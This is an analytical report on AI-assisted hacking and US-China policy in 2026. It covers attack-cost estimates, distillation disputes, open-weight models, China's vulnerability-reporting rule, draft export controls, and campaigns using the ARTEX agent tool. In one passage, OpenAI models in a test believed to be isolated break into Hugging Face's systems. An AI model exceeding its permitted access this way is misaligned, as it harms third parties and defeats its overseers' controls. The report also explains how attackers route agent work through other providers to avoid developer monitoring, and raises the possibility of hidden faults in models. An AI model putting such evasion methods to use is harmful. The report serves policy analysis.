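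*Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to nine months. These estimates leave out models that developers have not released to anyone. American developers found the encryption weaknesses with such models, so their lead in unreleased models may be longer, though Chinese developers may be holding models back too.

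### What a completed attack costs

An attacker with a weaker model can keep trying until an attempt works, so the average cost of a completed run is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. Suppose an attempt costs £65, the NCSC's figure for a different model on a different test. A completed run would then cost an average of £650 at a 10% success rate, which K3 achieved on The Last Ones, and £100 at 65%, the rate of the strongest closed models.

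An attacker who wants to be 90% sure of at least one success needs 22 attempts with the weaker model, costing £1,430, or three with the stronger one, costing £195. Any government could afford either. The estimate for K3 is very rough, though, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25% to 45%. Its average cost per completed run could therefore be between £150 and £26,000.

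Weaker models are often cheaper, so attackers can run more attempts to offset a lower success rate. In July AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its range cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2's price would offset a success rate about half that of Opus 4.6, but not one six or seven times lower. DeepSeek V4-Pro's price would offset even the larger gap if the model could finish the range, but it got less far on The Last Ones than an American model that was seven months older and was not among the best at hacking even in its own time.

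K3.1 Pro's successful attacks cost about $42 each. That figure appears to exclude failed attempts, which an attacker also has to pay for. If failed attempts cost the same, the average cost per successful attack was about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version.

The sums assume that failure costs only money, but on a real network a failed attempt may also alert the defenders. Suppose one failure in five leads them to lock the attacker out for good. The model with a 10% success rate would then get in before being locked out about 36% of the time, however much money the attacker had, compared with about 90% for the model with a 65% success rate.

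Extra attempts are also useless when a model has no real chance of success. K3 didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any ExploitBench task, and K3.1 Pro didn't complete Zero Energy. An attacker would have little reason to expect ten times as many attempts to help, although these results don't prove that success was impossible. MIRI's estimate that the gains from extra inference eventually flatten out supports this conclusion.

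Extra compute is therefore a good substitute for a better model when an attacker has thousands of poorly defended targets and doesn't care which of them fall, but not when a spy agency needs to get into one well-guarded ministry unnoticed.

### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

China has far less compute than the United States, yet its models are only months behind. American officials attribute this mainly to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones.

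Distillation doesn't give a developer the stronger model's weights, but it lets the developer skip some of the most expensive work. A model may need thousands of attempts to learn to solve a hard problem, while a second model can learn from one successful solution. A solution that shows the reasoning is especially useful, because the second model can learn the steps as well as the answer.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms of use, often through accounts that hide who the customer is.

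In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to Congress. In April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, told federal agencies that foreign groups, most of them in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" of this kind, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). WYSU (2026) reported that the administration promised a crackdown.

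The most detailed official accusation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and had used resellers and shared subscriptions to get around American restrictions. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

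The Chinese embassy had called the White House's April accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*. The Chinese editors who introduced the translation in Huxiu see American security warnings about Chinese AI in general as lobbying to hold China back. Neither response addresses the specific allegations about accounts and traffic. American developers have a commercial interest in the dispute, but they also have the account records, and their claims fit those of the three agencies. It seems likely that large-scale distillation took place.

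Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the American response will frighten Chinese developers. Blocking them is difficult because a question sent for distillation may look just like one from a paying customer, and a company that loses one account can buy another through a reseller.

### How much of the gap does distillation close?

The three agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and say it makes development much faster and cheaper. There seems to be no public estimate of how many months it saves. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the disputed answers, which only the Chinese developers could do.

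Developers use trillions of tokens in the first stage of training, but later training, in which a model learns to reason and use tools, needs much less data. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its own R1 model, and their mathematics and programming improved a great deal. If each answer was a few thousand tokens long, the total was a few billion. So the alleged billions of tokens are enough to matter, at least for skills that the stronger model displays in its answers.

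Hacking skill may be harder to copy than other abilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's poor exploit results. Safeguards on American models block many answers about exploits, so a developer that trains on those models' output gets few examples to learn from. If this is right, safeguards against misuse also slow down developers trying to copy American models.

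Timing is a simpler explanation than The Decoder's. American models made their own big advance in exploitation only in April 2026, three months before K3 came out. A model that was five months behind would have missed that advance even if Moonshot had never distilled anything. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 also don't fit The Decoder's explanation very well, because that model lagged less in hacking than it did overall.

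K3.1 Pro is even harder to explain as a copy. Very few people could use Mythos 5, so Moonshot is unlikely to have collected many of its answers. Moonshot could have used Fable 5, which has the same underlying model, but Fable's strong safeguards should have kept most hacking out of the answers. Moonshot may have distilled general skills, such as planning a long task and recovering from mistakes, that also helped with hacking, or it may have trained K3.1 Pro on hacking tasks of its own. The test results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

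In a November report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), the Republican chairs of two House committees say that American firms also help supply the data used to train Chinese models. Even if distillation ended, Chinese companies would still have that source of data, their own research, and their smuggled and rented chips.

The crackdown may provide better evidence. If American developers block distillation and Chinese models then fall further behind, distillation was probably important, though tighter chip controls could have the same effect. K3.1 Pro shows no such slowdown in hacking ability, but Moonshot may have collected much of its training data before the crackdown had any effect. The safest conclusion for now is that distillation saves Chinese developers time and money, but nobody outside those companies knows how much.

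### What published weights do to access policy

Neither Washington nor Beijing can shut off Kimi K3 the way Washington shut off Fable 5 in June. Governments therefore have to act before the weights are published, which leaves very little time. Moonshot's schedule left 11 days between K3's release as a service and the publication of its weights, and the British and American testers used seven of them. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major Chinese release. That would warn defenders earlier, but the department still couldn't stop a Chinese company from publishing its model.

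Published weights also let foreign hackers use AI models without American developers seeing what they do. If the group behind GTG-1002 switched from Claude to its own copy of a Kimi model, the first sign of an attack would have to come from a victim's network. The group would not need to remove any safeguards from K3.1 Pro, which refused none of AISI's hacking tasks.

Running K3 takes expensive hardware, though. At one byte per weight, it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, or about 20 Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $600,000 at roughly $30,000 each. An intelligence service could easily afford that, but most criminals would have to rent the hardware or use a hosted copy, and the provider can close their accounts. Compressing the weights would reduce the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

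For a dependent state, $600,000 is a modest price for a model that neither Washington nor Beijing can turn off. K3 is good enough to help check a ministry's software for flaws, and officials don't have to show that software to a foreign company. European officials had to negotiate over that kind of access before ENISA could use Mythos. Woodward and Rogoyski consider open-weight models a more capable but more politically exposed backup than people commonly assume. A country that builds its defences around Chinese models may come under American pressure to stop, and it has no guarantee that Moonshot will publish the next version.

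China is courting the countries that American access lists left out. The day after K3's release, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He promised cooperation in Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia through a new international organisation. The Financial Times' list of countries with access to Mythos included none from those regions. A free model that is five months behind is attractive to governments that can't buy access to the best one.

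Private companies also use open-weight models for defence. In July 2026 several OpenAI models, running with reduced safeguards in a test that OpenAI believed was isolated, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models. Hugging Face used open-weight models to fight off the intrusion, according to The Decoder. A company under attack may not want to send its logs and passwords to an outside AI service, and it wouldn't want that service's safeguards to mistake its defensive work for an attack and block it.

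### The House report on Chinese models

The two House chairs think Americans have become too dependent on these models. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. The House Intelligence Committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but many small and rural phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove it.

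The chairs say American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, often without keeping track of where. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor. The chairs regard open release as a Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, find out where the models are running, and build American open-weight models that can compete.

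Chinese AI models are only partly comparable to Huawei's network equipment. A phone company has to send people up masts to replace radio equipment, while a firm that uses a standard Chinese model can often switch to another model in days. Switching takes longer if the firm has retrained the model on its own data or built products around the model's particular behavior. A model running on a company's own computers also doesn't need to send anything to China.

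Kimi K3 could still contain hidden faults. The chairs warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, such as writing insecure code when a particular subject comes up. This is hard to rule out because nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it will do so. That is a good reason to keep untested models away from the controls of a power station, but a much weaker reason to stop a shop from using one to answer customers' questions.

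The chairs concede in their own findings that the United States has no open-weight model that competes on price and performance, which is the best argument against a broad ban. Williams (2026) had already warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. American startups and large technology companies raised a related objection in July, after reports of possible restrictions. Without a good replacement, a ban would raise these companies' costs and take useful tools from American defenders, while foreign hackers would keep their copies.

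## China: vulnerability reporting, the security ministry and controls on its own AI

The House chairs fear hidden faults in Chinese AI models. Chinese law also gives the government a way to learn about flaws in ordinary software before they are fixed. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had 48 hours to report any flaw they learn of in their products. The Chinese government also has fears about American AI, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls on Chinese AI.

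### The 48-hour rule

The 2021 rule covers almost any software or hardware that connects to a network. If a product has a flaw, its maker must tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology which product and version is affected, how the flaw works and how much harm it could do. People who find flaws in someone else's product are encouraged, but not required, to report them. Until a flaw is public, they may not tell any foreign person or organization about it except the product's manufacturer.

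The duty extends to the Chinese subsidiaries of American groups, according to Linklaters' *US China tech between an IT rock and a hard place*. The law firm warns that American export rules may require a licence for the same disclosure, which companies are unlikely to get within two days.

Since September 2026 the EU has also required manufacturers to report flaws within 24 hours, but only those that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found yet, which are the most useful to hackers.

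The industry ministry reads the duty broadly. In 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used worldwide, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended its cooperation with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the firm had not promptly told the ministry too. Log4j was not Alibaba's own product, so Chinese companies had reason to conclude that officials also expected to hear early about flaws in foreign software.

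### How flaws get to the Ministry of State Security

China's industry ministry collects vulnerability reports as part of its job of getting software fixed. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry's database also shared reports with other bodies, including a bureau of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the civilian intelligence agency.

The MSS also runs its own vulnerability database, which security companies supply. The same researchers counted about 150 companies that had together promised to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. In 2017 the American security firm Recorded Future found that the database published serious flaws unusually late, which suggested that someone was first checking whether they were useful for spying. After the firm pointed this out, the operators changed the publication dates of nearly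 all the late entries it had identified.

Hacking contests are another source of vulnerabilities. Chinese teams used to win large prizes at contests abroad by breaking into phones and browsers. In 2018 the government stopped them from going, and Chinese companies set up the Tianfu Cup in China. A researcher won $200,000 at the first Tianfu Cup for taking over an iPhone. Apple fixed the flaws about two months later, but American officials concluded that Chinese state hackers had already used the exploit to spy on Uyghurs, according to MIT Technology Review.

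Private contractors do much of the hacking. On 26 August 2026 the US Justice Department seized web domains used by a group the FBI calls QTFY. The group had built QScan, a scanning platform that automated reconnaissance years before AI agents could do it, and a network of relays to hide the origin of its traffic. Lee writes that the group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the MSS and the Chinese army. The group got into American energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in September 2024, and in June 2026 it scanned an American election system without getting in.

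### Did the reported flaws reach state hackers?

The iPhone case is the best public evidence that a flaw went from a Chinese researcher to the state's hackers, but it happened almost three years before the reporting rule. Chat messages leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, another contractor, suggest that the police ministry also received Tianfu Cup exploits and could pass them to companies like i-Soon.

The evidence that the reporting rule led Chinese groups to use more zero-days rests mostly on timing. Microsoft said in 2022 that their use had increased and that this "likely" reflected the rule's first full year. That is plausible, but the groups were also becoming more skilled and defenders were getting better at spotting zero-days, so the recorded number would probably have risen without the rule.

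In July 2025 Chinese groups began exploiting flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint at about the time Microsoft was giving security companies advance details of the flaws. Microsoft investigated whether one of its Chinese partners had leaked the details, but it did not publish proof of a leak. It then stopped sending sample attack code to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government.

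Nobody seems to have publicly traced a break-in to a particular report filed under the 2021 rule. Such a link would be very hard to prove, since two people can find the same flaw independently and the government doesn't publish what it shares with the MSS. It's reasonable to believe that the MSS sees many of the reports, but any estimate of how often it uses them is a guess.

The United States also keeps software flaws secret for spying, as the NSA did with the one EternalBlue exploited. But American law does not require every software company to report its unfixed flaws to the government.

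### If AI finds far more flaws

If the MSS received reports of 2,000 unfixed flaws a year, roughly the number the security companies promised, and each took 60 days to fix, it would know of about 330 flaws that attackers could still use on an average day. If AI helped companies find ten times as many, the figure would rise to 3,300. If the extra work also doubled the time a fix takes, it would rise to about 6,600. Such a delay is plausible, because maintainers were already asking Anthropic to slow down in the first weeks of Project Glasswing.

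Most of those flaws would be useless to a spy. Analysts used to have to find the useful ones by hand, and an agency with a few hundred specialists could not have studied thousands of reports properly. A model can sort the reports, and the better models can also write the exploits.

The rule may matter less in future, though, for two reasons. An agency with a good enough model can search for flaws itself, in software it chooses, instead of waiting for whatever companies report. A secret flaw is also worth less when thousands of people are searching the same code with similar models, since one of them may well find it and get it fixed. An agency that expects this has a reason to exploit flaws quickly, which would be bad for anyone slow to install updates.

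The rule would still be valuable for products that outsiders can't easily examine, such as equipment whose code only the manufacturer has. A foreign company that uses AI in a Chinese office to check its private code might have to report every serious flaw it finds within two days, which seems a good reason to do that work outside China.

### Chen Yixin's warning

In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out six major risks from AI in the journal of China's internet regulator. The first was the political risk of people using AI to spread rumours and stir up opposition cheaply (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

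On hacking, Chen named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade". He wrote that some countries and organisations could now quickly find large numbers of flaws, link them into a route through a network and complete difficult attacks, which posed serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China or mention China's own hacking.

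Chen's fear is reasonable. British and American officials interpreted the same test results in much the same way, and in June the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had warned that frontier models could change hacking within months. China also had a grievance, because Anthropic's terms kept Chinese companies from using Mythos to check their own software. But Chen's description of the threat would also fit his own ministry quite well. The ministry receives unfixed flaws under the 2021 rule, and Anthropic had linked the targets of GTG-1002, the espionage campaign run largely by Claude, to the ministry's interests.

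Martin noted that reports of flaws had reached record levels since June but that nobody had yet seen a proportionate rise in attacks.

### Chinese accusations against the United States

China has made more specific accusations about attacks that did not involve frontier models. On 19 October 2025 the MSS accused the NSA of a long campaign against the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's official time. The MSS said the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from employees' phones in 2022, then used stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers in 2023. It said the NSA later deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to reach the system that broadcasts precise time.

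Power grids, phone networks and banks need their clocks to agree, so shifting the official time might disrupt many of them at once. The ministry said it had stopped the attack and reported no disruption. If the account is accurate, the NSA may have been pre-positioning, as American officials accuse Volt Typhoon of doing.

China's national computer emergency team published a technical analysis, which many accusations of this kind lack, and the target is one the NSA would plausibly want. But the evidence comes only from the Chinese government, and no independent investigator has confirmed who was responsible. The American embassy neither confirmed nor denied the attack and replied that China was the most active cyber threat to the United States.

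In an earlier case, in April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and offered a reward for help in catching them. The police accused the three of cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games, which the city had hosted that February.

### China's own tools and defences

China was interested in finding software flaws automatically before it developed language models. In 2016 DARPA, the American defence research agency, held a contest in which programs found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help. Chinese organisations began holding similar contests the next year, and military universities were among the entrants.

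There is less public evidence of a Chinese counterpart to Project Glasswing. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 on some simulated attacks, but nobody has published a test of how well it finds new flaws. The two undergraduates at a Hunan university in Anthropic's September report chose Claude for their flaw-finding programme. That may mean Chinese models were not good enough for the job at the time.

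State-linked hackers use Chinese models for easier work. According to Lee, the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that these groups more than doubled their attacks after they began using DeepSeek and other open models for reconnaissance and writing malware. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform where hackers could practise attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure and perhaps train AI to help.

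China relies largely on legal duties and on replacing foreign products to protect its own infrastructure. A regulation that took effect on the same day as the reporting rule gives operators of critical infrastructure extra security duties, and since November 2025 they have had to report serious incidents within an hour. A 2022 directive, which The Wall Street Journal described in 2024, required state-owned companies to replace the foreign software in their IT systems by 2027.

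Replacing foreign software makes it harder for American agencies to get into Chinese systems through an American supplier, but it also gives up some protection. Microsoft's Chinese customers get the same security fixes as everyone else, whereas nobody outside China has much reason to find and fix flaws in a Chinese operating system. Chinese defenders have to do that work themselves, and until recently they had only weaker AI models to do it with.

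The day after Chen's article, China's internet regulator published guidance on AI risks. It focuses on agents and robots and treats "loss of control" as a core danger. The guidance isn't binding, but China already requires AI services offered to the public to pass a security review and register before launch, while the American review system remains voluntary.

### The draft export controls of October 2026

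In the same article, Chen attacked foreign export controls and closed models, and called AI an "international public good". About a month later, on 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed their own controls.

Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* (2026) reports that Chinese officials had been considering stronger measures. They had been in closed-door talks since June about foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones. One option was to keep the most capable future models within China.

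The draft from China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) is milder. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001. Of these, 23 concern AI, and the rest are in medicine and solar power. China bans the export of technologies in one part of the catalogue and requires a licence for those in the other. Companies can freely export anything not listed, as long as they register the contract, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*.

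Two of the draft's entries directly concern hacking. One would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and keeps altering it, and the other would require a licence for AI that helps find flaws. The distinction makes sense, because defenders need to find flaws but rarely need malware that changes its appearance. The draft would also ban exports of models trained on the state's most sensitive data and of high-performance agents built for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

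Rong (2026), in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, goes through the technical limits. A model's core technology would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights)
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

Agent technology would need a licence if, for example, it could reliably break a job into 20 or more steps or coordinate at least 60 agents at once. The threshold for computing clusters is 10,000 AI chips.

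Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed two trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion but falls under the draft controls because of its ranking. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, so of these four models, the controls would mainly affect ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

Future open-weight releases would be treated slightly differently. According to the commerce ministry's spokesperson, publishing restricted technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, so a company could in effect file the form and go ahead. The rule is generous, but Moonshot would still have to tell the government before publishing the weights of its next large model. If Beijing ever wanted to stop such releases, it could start by making the licence less automatic. A dependent state that plans to rely on Chinese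 models should probably watch that provision more closely than the technical limits.

The controls would have little effect on ordinary foreign customers, because they would not cover use of a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Installing the model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. But a Chinese company that used its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence.

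The public had until 15 November to comment, but a registration requirement took effect at once. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or let a foreigner take control of its owner. They must name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. The requirement also covers deals that were already under way.

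The condition about foreign control looks like a response to the case of Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Manus agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026. Rong thinks the case helped bring about the new controls.

The ministry's spokesperson gave two main reasons for the AI controls. One was to keep dangerous technology, such as automatic malware, away from terrorists and other hostile groups that could use it to attack infrastructure. The other was to encourage openness and cooperation, which explains the exemptions rather than the controls. The spokesperson also said the controls were routine and not aimed at any country. Rong is more candid and calls the list a bargaining chip in international talks about AI.

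### How the draft differs from the American order

China's draft and the US order of June 2026 both restrict AI exports, but they are very different legal instruments. The US order was a private letter to one company, Anthropic, about two named models. It took effect the same day and cited no published standard from which Anthropic could have known in advance that Fable 5 was too capable to sell abroad. China's draft sets general limits for every exporter and was published for comment.

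The June order covered the use of a model that stayed on Anthropic's servers, which may not count as an export. China would not restrict such use but would control the transfer of the technology itself, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "export".

The Chinese draft resembles the Diffusion Rule of January 2025 more than it does the June order, because it has the same limit of 10^26 operations and similar exemptions for open-weight models and for use through a developer's service. The United States formally withdrew most of that rule while China was collecting comments on its own draft.

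The tidier form still leaves companies with uncertainty. Nobody can know for certain whether a model in development will rank among the world's top ten. The announcement also lets the commerce ministry require registration in other cases by sending a notice, a power similar to Commerce's use of letters. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that other laws, rather than the catalogue, cover how officials decide on licences. Beijing can also act without any published rule, as it did when it held up imports of Nvidia's H200 chips.

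### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Little public information is available for 2025. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea that October, Xi listed AI among the areas where the two countries could cooperate, but they announced no talks on it. In December the Financial Times reported that Washington had shelved plans to punish the MSS for the Salt Typhoon intrusions, so as not to upset a trade truce. If that is right, the United States was willing to tolerate Chinese hacking to keep relations calm in other areas.

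The United States and China agreed to start new talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former American officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington a useful view of China's progress and weaknesses. Beijing presumably expects to learn the same about the United States.

China and the United States held the first session of their AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Chinese commerce ministry announced the session but did not describe what anyone said.

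Xi then made a state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. The governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence".

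They agreed on little else. Trump said he would leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). American officials had announced the plan for an incident line before the two leaders met (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

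The quoted passages do not mention hacking or define an incident. The 2026 statements on AI contain nothing as specific as the promise Xi and President Obama made in 2015 that their governments would not steal trade secrets by hacking. Each government denies or refuses to discuss most of the operations the other complains about, and could do so just as easily over a special line.

The channel could be more useful for accidents. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company during testing, as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might well mistake it for an NSA attack, so Washington would have good reason to call first and explain.

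## ARTEX: the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026

A government can use a hotline for AI incidents only if it has some idea who is attacking it. Attackers became harder to identify in autumn 2026, when spies and thieves began using the same free hacking tool. A Chinese engineer had published the tool, ARTEX, in July. By the end of November, attackers had used it against South Korean banks, European and Latin American foreign ministries and, according to news reports, American intelligence agencies.

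### What ARTEX does

ARTEX automates penetration testing, the practice of breaking into an organisation's systems with its permission to find weak points. It has no AI model of its own and connects to an outside one such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026). The user sets a goal, and ARTEX coordinates agents that work towards it, from reconnaissance to copying out data. Some agents plan, and others carry out the steps with common security tools. When a step fails, they try a variation or move on to something else.

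ARTEX was free to download, whereas the hackers behind GTG-1002, the 2025 espionage campaign, had to build a similar framework themselves. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

ARTEX's developer uses the name Autumn-27 on GitHub, a code-sharing website. The Wall Street Journal identified the person behind the account as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer, according to *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026). On 8 October the developer said that ARTEX was for learning, research and authorised testing, denied responsibility for crimes committed with it, and stopped releasing the code. Other developers had already made copies by then. Greig (2026) reports that at least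 one Chinese company now sells access to a version of ARTEX.

### The South Korean bank breaches

The attacks that made ARTEX notorious ran from late September to early October. They affected at least five lenders: Shinhan, KB Kookmin, Hana, BNK Busan and Yegaram Savings Bank (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*). The Straits Times counted at least nine banks that had disclosed attacks or that local media had named as targets.

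The damage was uneven. Yegaram reported that the breach affected 40,000 people and Shinhan reported 25,000, while KB Kookmin reported 119 and Hana 89. Shinhan customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits were exposed, which scammers could use to pose as loan officers. South Korea's financial regulator warned customers to expect such scams.

The attacker seems to have got in through secondary systems. At one bank this was a service brokers use to check the progress of loan applications, and at another it was a system that supports employees' mobile work. The head of the Financial Services Commission admitted to parliament that the official response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas".

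In *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, the security firm CrowdStrike linked all the attacks it examined to one internet address. The server at that address was running ARTEX and had a folder that was open to the public. A file in the folder led to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's ARTEX settings and records of past AI sessions.

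In one session the user asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology and lived in Maoming, Guangdong province. CrowdStrike thinks these details probably belong to the attacker. But the user had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19, and people sometimes invent details on CVs. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that CrowdStrike could not confirm the link between the CV and the attacker. The company was moderately confident only that the attacker spoke Chinese and wanted money.

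South Korean police were even more cautious and had not ruled out an organised group. They had found 28 internet addresses linked to the attacks, most of which were used to hide the attacker's real location.

### Which models the bank hacker used

Some reports said the attacker had used Claude, probably confusing Anthropic's Claude models with Claude Code, its programming agent, which users can connect to other companies' models. CrowdStrike found that the main model behind ARTEX was DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and that the attacker ran separate Claude Code sessions with Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6.

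DeepSeek's model therefore did most of the work of finding weaknesses and breaking in. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attacker asked Claude to find groups on the messaging app Telegram where Koreans trade stolen data. If that happened in one of the Claude Code sessions CrowdStrike described, the answer came from GLM or Grok. GLM and Grok may also have helped with the hacking, because the open folder contained instructions in Chinese for using Claude Code as a penetration tester.

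The difference matters for any policy that relies on developers to spot misuse. The attacker was using Anthropic's program, but unlike in GTG-1002, the instructions went to DeepSeek, Z.ai and xAI, or to whoever was hosting their models, so Anthropic probably saw very little.

### Storm-0940 and ConnectWise

On 21 October Microsoft accused a group aligned with the Chinese state of using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) calls the group Storm-0940. According to IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026), the group had been stealing data since 2021, usually by trying common passwords on many accounts or exploiting internet-facing systems.

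Its biggest success came through ConnectWise, which sells software for managing other companies' computers. ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service copies customers' data from Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace, so customers had given it wide access to their systems. The hackers obtained the service's credentials in mid-October and could then sign in to customers' systems as the backup service. ConnectWise shut down several services on 17 October and began restoring them four days later.

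Microsoft says the group reached more than 2,250 tenants, which are individual customers' Microsoft 365 set-ups. It found follow-on activity in "multiple customer environments" but did not say how many customers the hackers had compromised. In some cases the agents changed passwords and permissions so that the group could return. A successful sign-in doesn't prove that the hackers took anything, so the number of real victims could be far below 2,250.

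The most quoted figure from the campaign is 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute. Microsoft applies it to the ConnectWise attack, but *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) also reports it as the peak of an earlier password-guessing campaign that failed. The earlier campaign made more than 151,000 failed attempts on 327 accounts over four days, an average of about 26 a minute, and would have taken less than an hour at the peak rate.

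Nearly 98% of the responses were lockouts, the standard defence that blocks an account after too many wrong passwords, so perhaps 3,000 of the 151,000 attempts tested a password at all. The agents' speed gave them almost no advantage against this old and cheap defence.

The attackers' speed after getting in is more worrying. In several cases, Storm-0940 gained privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours from first targeting an organisation. Canadian officials described incidents that were just as fast. Many organisations have nobody watching their alerts at night or at weekends, but agents, as Microsoft points out, keep running through the weekend.

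Most of Storm-0940's targets resisted the attacks, but Microsoft says the group gained lasting privileged access at "many organizations". Even a small success rate across hundreds of targets would produce many breaches.

### Vapor Panda: nine victims or 140?

A week later CrowdStrike reported a separate espionage campaign by a Chinese state-backed group it calls Vapor Panda. From 17 October the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telecoms companies, a European prime minister's office and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy.

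CyberScoop reported in its headline that the group had compromised 140 targets in 11 days. CrowdStrike made the weaker claim that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence of a break-in (Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*). It had confirmed the hackers' activity inside only nine organisations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). The true number of serious intrusions is probably between nine and 140, and even nine in 11 days would be a good result for a small team.

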